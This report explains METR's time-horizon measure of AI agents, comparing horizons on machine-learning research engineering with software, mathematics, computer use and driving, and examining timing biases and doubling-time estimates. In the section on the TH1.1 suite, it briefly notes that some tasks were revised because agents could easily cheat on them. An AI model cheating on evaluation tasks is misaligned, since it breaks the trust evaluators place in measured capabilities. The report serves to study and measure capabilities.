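# AI task horizons on machine-learning research engineering compared with other domains

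## What a task horizon measures, and what it means for two horizons to track each other

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that let it write code, run it, read the output and try again without a person directing each step. An agent's task horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people take to do them. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best agents on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

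Research engineering is the practical side of machine-learning research, which includes writing training code, running experiments, finding out why a run failed, and making slow code fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how agents have changed work inside the company, gives examples such as launching and monitoring training runs and writing the code that serves a finished model to users. One of METR's test problems is to make a script that finetunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data) run faster without changing its behaviour. A more ordinary software task in the same collection is to convert data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

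AI companies build their next models through research engineering, so an agent that is good at it could speed up AI development. If horizons on this work match horizons on general software tasks, measurements of the software horizons can serve for both. Otherwise, a forecast based on software horizons will predict the automation of AI research too early or too late.

### From test results to a horizon

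METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no usable time exists, someone estimates one. An agent then attempts the same task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as human times rise, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the pattern:

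P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of t adds one to log₂ t, which divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. For multiple-choice tests, METR adds a term for lucky guesses.

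Take an agent with β = 0.6 and a horizon of 4 hours. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Human time for the task | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 2 hours | 1 doubling shorter | 65% |
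| 4 hours | at the horizon | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. At that length, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by β = 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 4 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. This fivefold difference agrees with the results of Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A steeper curve narrows the difference. With β = 1.2 and the same 4-hour horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 48 minutes. Two domains can therefore have the same 50% horizon but 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of two.

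The value of the slope depends on the base of the logarithm. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the curve with natural logarithms and gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). A slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes about 0.87 in this form. Using 0.6 without converting it gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes instead of 48.

The choice of curve also affects the horizons. In the same post, METR tried reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve gives near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents still fail a few of them, and those failures flatten the fitted curve. To show how large this effect can be, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its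 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

### Two misreadings, and the choice of human

A 4-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates. In clarifications for METR in January 2026, Kwa described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which a thousand people could split between them, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as a 1,000-hour task.

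The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs automated. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR's tasks leave nearly all of that out. Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix. Some work is worth handing to an agent only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The horizon's 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary a great deal. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

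The human time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real issues from one of METR's own repositories and timed both the people who maintained the code and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A METR horizon is thus closest to the time a task takes a capable newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks context (prior familiarity with the project). If tasks in one domain are timed with insiders and tasks in another with newcomers, the first domain will show a shorter horizon even where the agent is equally good at both.

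### Level, rate and lag

Level is how long a horizon is at a given date, and rate is how fast it grows. Rate is usually stated as a doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the frontier horizon, the longest that any agent has reached so far, to double. A doubling time needs a stated period because the estimate can vary with the period chosen. METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January on an enlarged set of tasks and gave doubling times of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

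The claim that research-engineering horizons track software horizons could mean that the two are equal, so that an agent with a 4-hour horizon on one has a 4-hour horizon on the other. It could also mean only that they have the same doubling time, such as four months, whatever their lengths. Or it could mean that the ratio between them stays constant, with one horizon always a quarter of the other, for example.

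If both horizons grow exactly exponentially, equal doubling times and a constant ratio are equivalent. Measured horizons are less regular, so one can hold without the other. Growth in both domains can speed up together, keeping the ratio constant even though neither has a fixed doubling time. Trends fitted to different years can also have the same doubling time while the ratio between the horizons drifts. Checking the ratio requires measurements of both domains at the same dates, preferably with the same agents, while comparing doubling times requires only a trend line for each domain.

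A constant ratio amounts to a delay. Suppose that one domain's horizon is R times another's and that both double every T months. The domain with the shorter horizon needs log₂ R doublings to reach the other's present level, and each takes T months, so:

lag = T × log₂ R

A 16-fold gap is four doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the lag is 16 months. In METR's comparison of domains, horizons for computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, were about one-fiftieth as long in March 2025 as those for mathematics, science questions and software. METR put the delay at about two years. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which gives a lag of 23 months at the same rate.

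The formula also works for a domain that is ahead. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies an approach borrowed from METR to a benchmark of machine-learning problems, estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and finds that horizons double every 4.8 months. METR's figure for the same model is 12 hours, and the formula converts this roughly threefold difference into a lead of eight months. The best WeirdML horizon was indeed about 12 hours in June 2025, eight months before Opus 4.6 appeared. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the interval around the 38-hour estimate runs from 22 to 62 hours.

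When two domains have different doubling times, the lag between them changes over time. Suppose the horizon in one domain doubles every four months and the horizon in another doubles every six. In two years the faster one doubles six times and grows 64-fold, while the slower one doubles four times and grows 16-fold, so the ratio between them quadruples. If they started level, the slower one needs 36 months to reach the length the faster one reached in 24, and this lag keeps growing. A domain that starts with a much shorter horizon can therefore overtake another within a few years if its horizon doubles modestly faster.

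Rates are also easier to measure. If the human times in a domain are all too long by the same factor, perhaps because the people timed were newcomers, every horizon is too long by that factor but the doubling time is unchanged. An unusually easy set of tasks likewise raises all agents' horizons together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than any one model's horizon.

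This protection fails when the error changes with task length. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from public software projects, the same team found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on its own tasks with 2024 models. It suspected that the difference came from the human times, which were annotators' estimates. If annotators underestimate the easiest issues most, the horizons of weaker, mostly earlier models come out too short and growth looks too fast. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's measure on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different irregularity. Tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the human time rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If other domains have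 a similar flat stretch, a domain whose horizon is still passing through it could show a short doubling time that will not last.

### Why machine-learning work might behave differently

A programmer who repairs a web page can often test the fix in seconds. Someone who changes a training method has to train a model to see whether the change helped, which can occupy expensive processors for hours or days. Two runs of the same code from different random starting points end with slightly different scores, so someone has to repeat the run to check whether a small gain was due to chance. Mistakes can also make the model a little worse without crashing anything. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle where there was no clear feedback loop, and few of the tasks in their suite required careful use of a limited resource. Developers also find it harder to train models for such work, because reinforcement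 learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, suits problems that a program can check at once. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that this method is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction.

Other features of machine-learning work could lengthen its horizons. Much research engineering produces a number, such as a running time or a loss (a model's prediction error), that a program can score automatically. METR remarked that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to do particularly well on optimisation tasks of this kind. Human time also includes waiting. If a person spends half of an eight-hour task watching a training run, the wait makes the task longer but no harder, and an agent that can do the task gets credit for all eight hours.

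Such obstacles might lower the horizon, slow its growth, or both. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as limited resources and changing environments. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but their success rates improved at a similar pace on both. This is some evidence that the obstacles lower the horizon rather than slow its growth, but it comes only from tasks that a program could score.

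## METR's software suite and the machine-learning tasks inside it

METR's main estimates are usually called software horizons, but the tasks behind them include machine-learning work. For the first version of the suite, TH1, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, supplied 97. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which agents and experts get the same number of hours. The other 66 form SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), which METR wrote to test single steps that take a programmer a few seconds, such as completing a word of code.

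| Collection | Task | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| HCAST | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| HCAST | Write a script that converts data files, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| HCAST | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster with custom graphics-processor code | 8 hours |
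| RE-Bench | Predict the best balance of model size and training steps for a large run, using only small runs | 8 hours |
| RE-Bench | Restore a language model with scrambled word representations | 8 hours |

METR included SWAA because early models failed nearly all longer tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, and GPT-3.5 passed 1% of HCAST and none of RE-Bench. METR's trend before GPT-4's release in 2023 is therefore based almost entirely on tasks of under a minute, and it is not direct evidence about research engineering.

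In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 from HCAST, dropped 15, and revised 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. HCAST now supplies 157 tasks, SWAA 66 and RE-Bench five. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The newest agents could still complete most of the tasks in the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

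### Human times and pass marks

The contractors who were timed on HCAST tasks worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks on a web page that stopped the clock as soon as they answered. TH1 uses more than 800 timed attempts, which total 2,529 hours.

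People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR uses only those successes to estimate how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. The pay scheme, for example, made it worthwhile to guess or to give up early and move on to another task. But people often succeed less than half the time on the longer tasks, so the recorded times may come from those who found the tasks easiest. The team therefore suspects that these times are too short.

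In their re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of TH1.1 tasks have estimated rather than measured human times. The share is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR has measured human times for only 5 of 31. These are probably the five RE-Bench tasks, since people worked on each of those for about eight hours. If so, the lengths of all the long tasks outside RE-Bench are estimates, and the only long tasks with measured human times are in machine-learning research.

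A program scores each attempt. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, and for the rest METR sets a target score, which it also gives to the people it times. RE-Bench has no target score because experts try to get the best score they can in a fixed time. To include RE-Bench in the success curve, Kwa and colleagues gave each of its tasks a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

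Eight hours means slightly different things in the two collections because HCAST times exclude people who failed, while RE-Bench pass marks are averages that include people's weak results.

Turning a score into a pass or a fail also makes gradual progress look sudden. If the pass mark is 0.60, an agent that always scores 0.58 has a success rate of 0%, while a successor that always scores 0.62 has a success rate of 100%. Kwa and colleagues tried using the raw scores instead, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a horizon of nearly two hours rather than about one. They think this method gets more information out of RE-Bench but overstates the horizons of recent models, because an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than matching people half the time.

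### The weight of machine learning in the headline horizon

RE-Bench makes up 4% of the tasks in TH1 and 2% of those in TH1.1. HCAST adds more machine-learning tasks. One, which takes experts hours, is to fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a popular library for building models. But Kwa and colleagues don't say how many HCAST tasks belong to each subject, and neither their paper nor METR's posts of January and March 2026 give a separate horizon for machine learning.

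RE-Bench has more influence than its small percentages imply. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a task from a family of 20 counts about 22% as much as a task that stands alone. Each RE-Bench task appears to be its own family and so has full weight. RE-Bench also supplied about half of TH1's tasks of eight hours or more, and the best agents' horizons depend heavily on such tasks.

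Kwa and colleagues publish success rates for each collection, which allow a rough comparison. The table below compares each agent's RE-Bench results with how often it should pass an eight-hour task of any kind, calculated from the TH1 horizons and the average slope of 0.6.

| Agent | 50% horizon | Success on HCAST | Predicted success at 8 hours | Success on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 30% | 3% | 0% |
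| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 46% | 8% | 11% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 54% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 58% | 13% | 4% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 65% | 20% | 40% |

The first four agents did about as well on RE-Bench as their horizons predict, or somewhat worse, while o3 did twice as well as its horizon predicts. But with only seven tasks, each accounts for 14 percentage points of the score. Running each task eight times adds less information than it seems to, because agents tend to pass every time or fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

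The pattern is clearer in two later Anthropic models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has an average success rate of 40% on the five remaining RE-Bench tasks, almost exactly what its time horizon predicts. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 averages 25% and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 97%, while a 12-hour horizon predicts just under 60%. On one of the four, which involves training a small chatbot, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

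About 15% of the suite is public, including all of RE-Bench. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced this drop almost entirely to the few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

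Because METR's software suite includes research-engineering tasks, comparing research engineering with METR's software horizon partly compares research engineering with itself, especially for recent agents. This overlap affects the older trend less. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis without RE-Bench and found the results largely unchanged, which is unsurprising because most agents at the time passed almost none of its tasks.

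### Newcomers and insiders

The human times in the suite come from people who are new to each task, and the comparison of maintainers with contractors shows how much this matters. Kwa and colleagues give both times for four of the issues, which came from the repository that holds METR's own analysis code:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step that failed with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
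| A resampling step that failed to reweight its data | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 93 min |
| Half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Comments to add across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

Maintainers judged all the solutions as they would a colleague's. The contractor's resampling fix needed changes before they could accept it. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools or the statistics it used. Agents knew both but had trouble with the wider codebase, and in 30 runs they never managed to add the comments, a task that took a maintainer five minutes.

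The ratios differ by more than a factor of three, but the extra time is similar in all four cases, at 64 to 93 minutes. This suggests that newcomers spend a roughly fixed amount of time learning their way around, rather than working many times more slowly throughout. A small test on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with this. The benchmark's annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Four issues they put at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two they put at one to four hours took between two and three hours.

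The difference matters when converting a horizon into the time a company's own staff would need. Dividing 12 hours by 5 to 18 gives an insider's horizon of between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours, but subtracting an hour and a quarter gives almost 11 hours. Four issues in one repository are too few to show which is closer, and learning a large company's training code probably takes much longer than learning that repository. Kwa and colleagues note that new engineers often take weeks to become productive.

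A fixed amount of time for newcomers to learn the code would also affect how fast horizons grow. If it were 76 minutes, a rise from 81 to 160 minutes in newcomers' time (about one doubling) would be a rise from 5 to 84 minutes in insiders' time (about four doublings). Horizons in insiders' time would then grow faster at first, and the two rates would converge as tasks became much longer than the time needed to learn the code.

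An agent's measured horizon depends on the skill of the people it is compared with, as well as their familiarity with the code. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals it timed. The same agent would therefore have a shorter horizon when measured against top engineers, even on code that was new to them.

### How firm the growth rate is

Kwa and colleagues found that task horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. TH1.1 gives shorter doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. TH1 gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so part of the faster recent growth in TH1.1 comes from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

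Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of people and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical by as much as one person tends to differ from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

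METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. If so, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, which makes the horizons of agents that can do the long tasks too short as well. In TH1.1, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. If typical professionals would need twice as long for the tasks at the upper end, the true rise is 7.5 doublings over the same period, and the doubling time falls from 131 days to about 114.

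Guessed times could instead make the horizons of the strongest agents too long. METR found that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR overestimated. One rough correction lowers the strongest agents' horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The correction hardly changes the horizons of agents before Opus 4.5, so it would slow only the most recent part of the trend. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one doubtful case, in which METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

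Even perfectly accurate times might not measure difficulty equally well at every length. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's time makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere their curve is close to METR's straight line. Their curve predicted agents' results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Horizon estimates changed most for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, with some moving outside METR's 95% intervals, and barely changed for the strongest agents.

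Overhead might explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people at work and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took up 25–75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. So a ten-minute task can be not much harder than a four-minute one.

The flat stretch affects the meaning of METR's trend more than its shape. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each agent, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. Once rescaled, these scores almost exactly match METR's horizons. So METR's graph may be a good record of steady improvement on this suite, even where a rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 overstates the gain in the difficulty of tasks an agent can do. The relationship may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

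*How to game the METR plot* raises a broader objection, that the steady trend follows almost automatically from fitting logistic curves and adding only models that seem likely to set a record. The curves do place horizons on a logarithmic scale, but METR fits them without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Nothing in the method forces records to arrive at regular intervals. It is less certain that they will keep doing so. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to the TH1.1 data, which matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

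The growth rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which an agent is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People fail more often on longer tasks, so the agent has a lower standard to meet on them.

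Under the logistic model, the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human curve grows faster than the agent's 50% horizon. Let β be the amount by which an agent's log-odds of success fall with each doubling of task length, and β_h the same amount for people. If an agent improves by Δ in log-odds at every length, its 50% horizon rises by Δ/β doublings, while the crossing point rises by Δ/(β − β_h) doublings. The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves. With β = 0.6, a β_h of about 0.43 would account for the difference between doubling times of 6.8 and 1.9 months.

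This measure relies on the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. By METR's usual method, the people it timed have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, even though it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because people had an incentive to give up early. The 1.9-month doubling time has the same weakness, so it is poor evidence that agents are improving faster than METR says. It does show that even the rate of improvement depends on what counts as success.

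### Realism and shared errors

Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's graph, argues in the AI publication Transformer against using other benchmarks to support the trend, because they share many of the suite's faults. He says that annotators guessed many of the human completion times, that the tasks are unrealistic, and that AI companies tune their models hard for all of these tests. The benchmarks could therefore show similar trends because they have similar errors.

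His objection to guessed times is strongest for horizon levels, because the suite typically has about four human attempts per task and almost none on its longest tasks outside RE-Bench. The November reanalysis suggests that guessed times have a limited effect on the doubling time. It doesn't resolve the other two objections, because it uses the same tasks and the same agents' results.

METR's own ratings partly support Witkin on realism. Kwa and colleagues rated how messy each task is by counting how many of 16 features it has. The average HCAST or RE-Bench task has 3.2, and none has more than eight. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature lowers agents' success rates by about 8 percentage points beyond what the length of the task predicts. Agents improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, gaining about 40 percentage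 points on those of under an hour between early 2023 and mid-2025. This is weak evidence about research itself, because even the messier half of the tasks is much tidier than a research project.

METR largely accepts the point about tuning. Any task that a program can score can also be used to train models, and AI companies train extensively on such tasks. METR concludes that to avoid any overestimate of real-world ability, it would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. Most of its tasks are private, and excluding the public ones changes few models' horizons by much. This suggests that memorised answers have little effect on most horizons, but it is little evidence about the effect of practice on similar problems.

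Tuning models to scorable tasks matters more for a comparison between domains than for either trend alone. If companies train their models on scorable tasks in both software and machine learning, both horizons will rise on benchmarks. The horizons could appear to rise together even if agents were improving at quite different rates on researchers' messy everyday work.

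## Horizons in mathematics, science questions, computer use, driving and cybersecurity

METR's own tasks cover only software and research, so in July 2025 it examined whether horizons in other kinds of work grow in the same way. METR relied almost entirely on results that already existed. It chose nine benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people take and for which many leading models had public scores. The main ones were:

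| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | A high-school mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours | An estimate of how contestants should divide the time |
| MATH | Mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty | A METR researcher who timed himself on 28 problems |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | The same researcher's typical times when practising for job interviews |
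| GPQA Diamond | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | Two experts' estimates for each question |
| OSWorld | Operating desktop programs | Lengths of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Operating websites | Records of people doing the tasks |
| Tesla FSD | Driving on public roads | Distance, converted at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

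### From published scores to horizons

METR had to guess many of the human times. For the three-hour mathematics contest, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives question times of about 5 to 24 minutes.

METR then lengthened the times for tasks that people often fail. The adjusted time is the total people would spend if they tried a task one after another until someone succeeded. People complete about 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the demonstration times by 0.72, making them 38% longer. On Mock AIME, it estimated that a strong contestant has a 98% chance of getting the first question right and a 10% chance on the last, so the last question counts as a task of about four hours, longer than the whole exam.

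METR did not adjust its own suite in this way, although people failed about half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The same adjustment could roughly double their lengths, so software horizons may look too short compared with those for mathematics and computer use.

Multiple-choice tests need another correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. If c is the chance of a lucky guess, the usual way to add it to the logistic curve is:

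P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

METR set c to 1/4 for questions with four choices and to 1/1000 for AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Under this formula, a model whose horizon equals the length of a four-choice question has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly, because it solves such questions half the time and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest.

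Finding the slope is harder. When a benchmark reports scores for individual tasks or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR searched for the horizon and slope that make those scores most likely. Many benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce. For these, METR assumed a slope of β = 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon at which the predicted average score matches the reported one.

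This assumption about the slope can cause large errors when a model's success rate is far from 50%. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 20 minutes and a model solves 90% of them. Its odds of success are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is 2.2/0.6 = 3.7 doublings above 20 minutes, or about 4.2 hours. With a slope of 1.2, it is 1.8 doublings above 20 minutes, or about 71 minutes.

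A wrong slope also distorts the growth rate, unlike a constant error in the human times. If an earlier model solved half the tasks, its horizon is 20 minutes with either slope. The improvement from 50% to 90% then counts as 3.7 doublings with one slope and 1.8 with the other, so the estimated doubling times differ by a factor of two.

METR checked the rough method against benchmarks for which it had detailed results. On its own suite, the rough horizons were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. The method did worse on LiveCodeBench, where it overestimated the growth rate because success falls much more steeply with task length than in METR's suite. METR's times for LiveCodeBench are 8 minutes for an easy problem and 40 for a hard one, a fivefold difference that implies a slope of roughly 1.4. For the slope to match that of METR's suite, hard problems would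 have to take people about 40 times as long as easy ones. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length.

### Levels and growth rates in 2025

METR fitted each trend only to models that set a new record on the benchmark. It measured the doubling time over the period when the horizon was within the benchmark's range of task lengths.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
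|---|---|---|
| Software (METR's suite) | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months (about 3 on Mock AIME) |
| Science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | 40–100 times shorter, or roughly 1–3 minutes | Similar to the domains above |
| Driving (Tesla) | — | About 20 months |
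| Video questions | No meaningful horizon | — |

Software horizons were in the middle of the group in both length and growth rate, and METR concluded that their fast growth was probably not an outlier. It found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

However, doubling times of 2 to 6 months are a wide range. If two horizons start equal, one that doubles every two months will be 16 times as long after a year as one that doubles every six. Some of the spread is probably noise, since METR warns against relying on the result for any single benchmark. The comparison is good evidence that fast exponential growth is common, but much weaker evidence that horizons in different domains grow at the same rate.

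Computer use is the clearest case of a horizon that grows at a similar rate but is much shorter. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why long measured horizons had not yet led to more automation, gives figures for OSWorld that agree with METR's estimate. People scored about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. A system that fails more than half of such tasks has a horizon of no more than a few minutes.

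Inaccurate clicking may explain the gap. In OSWorld's analysis of 550 failures, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. If clicking is the main obstacle, a model that clicks accurately could gain several doublings in time horizon at once, and the lag of about two years behind software would shrink quickly. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of finding buttons in an image, so METR doubts that clicking explains the whole gap.

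The horizon for driving grew more slowly than those in the other domains, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. METR used public records of how far Tesla cars travel in Full Self-Driving mode before the driver takes over, and counted each takeover as a failure. If failures happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is exp(−t/k). This equals one half when t = k × ln 2, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69k.

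This is weak evidence about driving in general. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data. Tesla owners may also use the system only on roads they expect it to handle. Driving is the only domain in the comparison that METR measured in ordinary use rather than on a benchmark. The slow growth of the driving horizon could be due to driving itself, to Tesla's technology, or to a general tendency for real-world performance to improve more slowly than benchmark scores. METR could not distinguish between these explanations with only one such domain.

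Forecasts depend on the assumed doubling rate. METR suggested that domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. A 2-minute horizon that doubles every six months would double ten times in five years and reach 34 hours. At Tesla's rate, it would double only three times and reach 16 minutes.

### Where length is a poor guide to difficulty

A horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. METR therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 in the relationship between task length and success. At that slope, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by less than 1.3.

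Video-MME is poorly suited to estimating a time horizon because accuracy on it falls only slowly as videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this decline to 50% gives a video length of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question, because they can skip to the relevant part.

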